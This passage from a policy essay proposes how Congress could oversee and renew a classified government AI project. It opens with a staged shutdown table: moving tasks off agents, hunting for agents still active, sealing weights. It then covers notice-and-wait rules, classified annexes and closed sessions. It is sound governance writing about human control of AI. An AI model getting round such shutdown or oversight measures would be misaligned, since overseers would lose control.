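| **First week** | Moves essential tasks to people or other software, then shuts down the agents that did them |
| **Second week** | Has a separate team check network records and passwords for agents that are still active |
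| **First 30 days** | Counts and seals the weights, then wipes and returns leased equipment |
| **After 30 days** | Keeps only guards, security engineers and a small safety team |

The War Powers Resolution offers a partial precedent for a shutdown period, since it gives a president up to 30 extra days to withdraw troops safely. The shutdown period for an AI project needs an equally firm end, or the executive could keep "winding down" a useful project for years. The law should also forbid making the models more capable during that period. If an agency can't replace an essential service in time, it could ask Congress for a short exception for that service alone.

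### When legislators don't know what they are renewing

A renewal vote is a useful check only if legislators know what the project does. The Defense Department would probably run a secret AI project as a special access program, which limits access more tightly than ordinary classification. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the department can't start such a program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. Those are the House and Senate committees on armed services and appropriations, and the appropriations subcommittees on defense.

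This "notice-and-wait" rule gives the committees, a small group, time to object, but if they do nothing, the program can begin without anyone's approval. The rule applies only to the start of a program, so the project could run for years without another wait. The same section requires annual reports, but an editorial note lists that requirement for termination at the end of 2021. Even when the law requires a report, the secretary of defense can restrict sensitive details to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and subcommittee, at most 12 people.

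The notice rules depend on the agency and on how the program is labeled. Outside the Defense Department and several other agencies, another provision of the U.S. Code requires notice to congressional leaders, who must also get a briefing before anyone spends money on the program. A second kind of restricted defense program can start before the 30 days are over if waiting would cause exceptionally grave harm to national security, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes federal law. The committees must then get notice within ten days. If the president treated some of an AI project's work as covert action, the first notice might go to only eight congressional leaders.

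A drafter could keep the notice and waiting period for renewals but reverse the default. The executive would have to send its report at least 60 days before the deadline, and the power would still end unless both chambers voted to extend it.

### Classified annexes and closed sessions

Congress often puts the secret parts of an intelligence bill in a classified annex. Members can read it in a secure room, but perhaps few do. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Psst, It's Classified. Don't Read It Before You Vote*, the Boston Globe found that only a dozen or so of the 327 House members who voted for one intelligence bill had read its classified parts. Members had to make an appointment, come without aides and promise not to discuss what they read. Some chose not to read them because they feared that doing so would limit what they could say in public.

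An annex may also be a weak place for limits on an AI project. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, argued in a letter to the Federation of American Scientists that only the annex's schedule of authorized spending has the force of law. On that view, a rule against giving agents control of weapons would not bind the project if it appeared only elsewhere in the annex, so it would have to be in the public text of the law.

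A member's access to classified documents depends partly on which committee holds them. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) explains that the House Intelligence Committee can refuse a request from a member outside the committee, or offer only a briefing. The House Armed Services Committee's rules give access to any member who asks. Personal staff in the House can't get clearance for the most tightly restricted intelligence, so members often have to judge technical material without their own advisers. NOTUS's *‘We Don’t Have the Full Picture’* quotes a senior congressional aide who asked, while Congress was debating a renewal of foreign surveillance law, "How am I supposed to advise my boss on what to do?"

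Section 215 shows how uneven access to information can affect a renewal. Before the February 2010 vote, the House Intelligence Committee invited every member to read a classified paper about the program, with officials available to answer questions, according to Lawfare. The committee did not offer House members an updated version before the February 2011 vote (International Business Times, *NSA FISA Metadata Program*). The committee's spokeswoman said the chairman had held classified briefings open to all members (International Business Times, *NSA FISA Surveillance Programs*). But a briefing is less useful than a document, because members have to know enough to ask the right questions.

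A closed session of the whole chamber would reach more members at once and let them argue over the evidence. The Senate must hold one if one senator moves for it and another seconds, while the House needs a majority vote. By the end of 2014, the Senate had held 57 since 1929, including one in June 1984 on a defense bill and anti-satellite missiles. The House had held only four since 1830, the latest in 2008 on surveillance law (Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*). Members who reveal what they hear can face punishment up to expulsion, so a closed session informs the vote but does little to help the public judge it.

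A renewal law could guarantee every member access to the full report and require a closed session in each chamber before the vote. It could also require a public summary. Rosenbacke and colleagues want classification to cover the content of records about AI decisions but never the fact that the records exist. The summary might give the number of serious incidents and the date of the last independent safety review. It would probably have to leave out the size of training runs, because their size could help a rival estimate how far behind it is.

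Wider access increases the risk of leaks. But Congress has only 535 voting members, and as the aide pointed out to NOTUS, hundreds of thousands of executive branch employees already hold clearances. The executive would still have a reason to deliver its report late. A drafter could weaken that incentive by allowing the 45-day extension only if every member had been able to read the report for at least 30 days before the original deadline.
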